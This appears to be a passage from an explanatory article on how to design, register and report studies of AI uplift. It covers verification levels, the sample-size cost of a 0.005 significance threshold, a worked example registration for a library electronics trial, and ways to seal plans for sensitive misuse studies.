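The guidelines also rank studies by how far outsiders can check them. At the first level, researchers disclose whether they took steps such as preregistering and sharing data. At the second, they share the materials themselves. At the third, an independent person confirms that the plan is complete and dated and that the code produces the reported numbers. At the fourth, other people rerun the analysis, try reasonable alternatives to it and repeat the study with new participants.

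The third level catches mistakes that registration cannot. For example, the manuscript submitted by Boayue and colleagues gives one measure of the combined evidence from the old and new experiments as 0.48 in the results and 0.059 in the discussion. Active Site has published its plan and analysis code, which covers part of the second level. Its data statement lists the registration documents but not the participants' individual results.

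One of the most useful suggestions is a template for stating conclusions, which requires the population, the type of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. A conclusion in this form is hard to turn into a claim about AI in general. Active Site's result would read: "Among novices in the Boston area, eight weeks' access to the leading models of mid-2025 changed the success rate on the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with internet search without AI."

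Few teams could follow all 33 guidelines, as the recommended sample sizes alone are demanding. Without better information, the guidelines recommend planning to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations at a threshold of 0.005. With 80% power, that takes 334 to 592 people, while the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110. The guidelines discourage partial adoption because strength in one of the five principles does not make up for a gap in another. Even so, a small team that names one outcome and fixes its sample size does better than one that registers nothing.

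### Testing the 0.005 threshold

The guidelines set a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims, but a looser one for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. They also recommend treating p-values as degrees of evidence and calling weaker results "suggestive" instead of dismissing them.

The required sample is proportional to the square of the sum of two numbers, one for the threshold and one for the power. For a two-sided test with 80% power, these sums are

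1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 at a threshold of 0.05, and

2.81 + 0.84 = 3.65 at a threshold of 0.005.

Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 requires 70% more people at 80% power with two-sided tests, and 89% more with one-sided tests, which many uplift researchers prefer.

To see what the extra participants buy, suppose researchers test 10,000 possible effects of AI, of which 1,000 are real.

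| | 0.05 | 0.005, same sample | 0.005, 70% more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effects detected | 800 | 500 | 800 |
| False positives | 450 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of significant results that are false | 36% | 8% | 5% |
| Average exaggeration of detected effects | 1.12 times | 1.29 times | 1.10 times |

A significance threshold of 0.005 works well against false positives, particularly when most of the ideas being tested are wrong. But a team that adopts it without recruiting more people will miss half of the real effects and overestimate the ones it finds by more than before. The threshold also protects only partly against flexible analysis. Ten independent tests at 0.005 carry about the same risk of a false positive as a single registered test at 0.05, and the registered test needs no extra participants.

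The p = 0.01 threshold suits claims of benefit better than findings of danger, because missing a danger can do far more harm than raising a false alarm. In a misuse study, it would also make a reassuring result easier to report, since a developer could truthfully say it found no significant uplift at that level. A misuse team would do better to register the largest uplift it considers tolerable and test whether the data rule out an uplift that large.

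### A model registration

Suppose a city's libraries run electronics workshops and are considering paying for an AI system to help beginners. They commission a trial in which people build a digital thermometer from a box of parts, some of which are unsuitable. The research team registers the following plan.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | Does access to the AI system increase the share of beginners who build a working thermometer in two four-hour sessions on consecutive days? |
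| Population | Adults who have never built a circuit, recruited through the libraries and willing to work with or without AI |
| Model version | Model A, version of October 1, 2026, with web search and image upload. If the developer withdraws it, the team stops recruiting and analyses the data it has |
| Control | The same laptops and internet access, with AI sites and AI search summaries blocked. Everyone has an hour of AI training before random assignment |
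| Primary outcome | The thermometer reads within 1 °C of a reference at three temperatures. The tester does not know who built it |
| Smallest effect of interest | 15 percentage points, the gain at which the libraries would pay for the system |
| Sample size | 276 people per group |
| Main analysis | A two-sided z-test that keeps everyone in their assigned group, or Fisher's exact test if either group has fewer than five successes or failures |
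| First interim look | After 100 people, a statistician reports the overall success rate without separating the groups. If it is below 10% or above 80%, the team publishes the data, revises the task and registers a new study |
| Second interim look | After 138 people per group, an independent statistician compares the groups and stops the study only if p is below 0.0005 |
| Cheating | Participants can admit to using banned tools without losing pay. The team also reports an estimate adjusted for AI use |
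| Dropout | People who leave count as not having succeeded. A second analysis includes only those who attended both sessions |

A pilot study suggests that 30% of beginners will succeed without AI, so the smallest effect of interest would raise the rate to 45%. Because this is a new claim of benefit, the team accepts the 0.005 threshold and splits it between the two comparisons of the groups, with 0.0005 at the interim look and 0.0045 at the end. The total risk of a false positive therefore cannot exceed 0.005. The final threshold corresponds to 2.84 standard errors, and 80% power adds 0.84:

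n = (2.84 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 276 per group.

At a threshold of 0.05 with no interim comparison, 160 per group would be enough.

The first look guards against a task being much harder than the planners expected, which weakened Active Site's trial. It cannot favour either group, because nobody sees the groups separately. The second look is less valuable. The study could stop there only if the gap were about 21 points or more, so an early stop would probably exaggerate the benefit. If the true gain is 15 points, the study would stop at this look about one time in six. The team should state this risk in the registration, and could leave out the second look if it cares more about an accurate estimate than about saving money.

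The team also registers what it will conclude from each result. It uses the final p-value to decide whether AI helps or hinders at all, and a 90% confidence interval to compare the gain with 15 points. If 30% of the control group succeeds, the boundaries are roughly these:

| AI group's success rate minus the control group's | Registered conclusion |
|---|---|
| More than 22 points | AI helps, and the gain exceeds 15 points |
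| 12 to 22 points | AI helps, but the gain may be too small to justify the cost |
| 8 to 12 points | The study does not settle whether AI helps, or whether the gain reaches 15 points |
| −10 to 8 points | Any gain is smaller than 15 points, so the libraries should not pay |
| Below −10 points | AI makes beginners less likely to succeed |

Writing this table before the study begins lets whoever is paying for the study see its limits. If AI makes no difference, the study has about a 98% chance of ruling out a gain of 15 points. If the true gain is 10 points, the three middle conclusions are about equally likely. The libraries can then decide whether that is good enough or they want a larger study.

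Cheating in the control group matters most when the result is reassuring. If 10% of the group secretly uses AI, adjusting for it raises an upper limit of 14 points to 15.6, which no longer rules out a 15-point gain. The team therefore commits to drawing the fourth conclusion only if the adjusted estimate also supports it. If the main analysis and the analysis of people who attended both sessions support different conclusions in the table, the team reports that the question is unsettled.

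### Registering sensitive studies

Most of this form would be safe to publish even for a study of biological weapons. A team can publish the number of participants, the model version, the smallest effect of interest and the stopping rules, because these don't help anyone carry out an attack. It can seal the task instructions, the scoring scheme and the participants' answers, which are usually the dangerous parts.

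Researchers can seal a plan by publishing its hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the text. Changing one comma produces a different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long plan from its hash. Anyone who later receives the full plan can run the same program to check that the researchers have not altered it. A registry that keeps records private until a set date can serve the same purpose.

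A team could file five sealed plans with different primary outcomes and open only the one that worked, so the registry should publish the existence, date and general subject of every sealed plan. Nobody can judge a plan's quality from its hash, so the team also needs reviewers with permission to read the plan, perhaps at a government AI institute, who can approve the design before data collection as a journal does for a registered report. These reviewers would need a shared information-security framework, one of the solutions that emerged from Paskov and colleagues' interviews.

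The decision about publication should also be made before the study starts, so that the results cannot influence it. Active Site had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised its release. A similar board could agree in advance that the success rates, the effect and its interval will be published whatever they are, and leave only the sealed material to review later.
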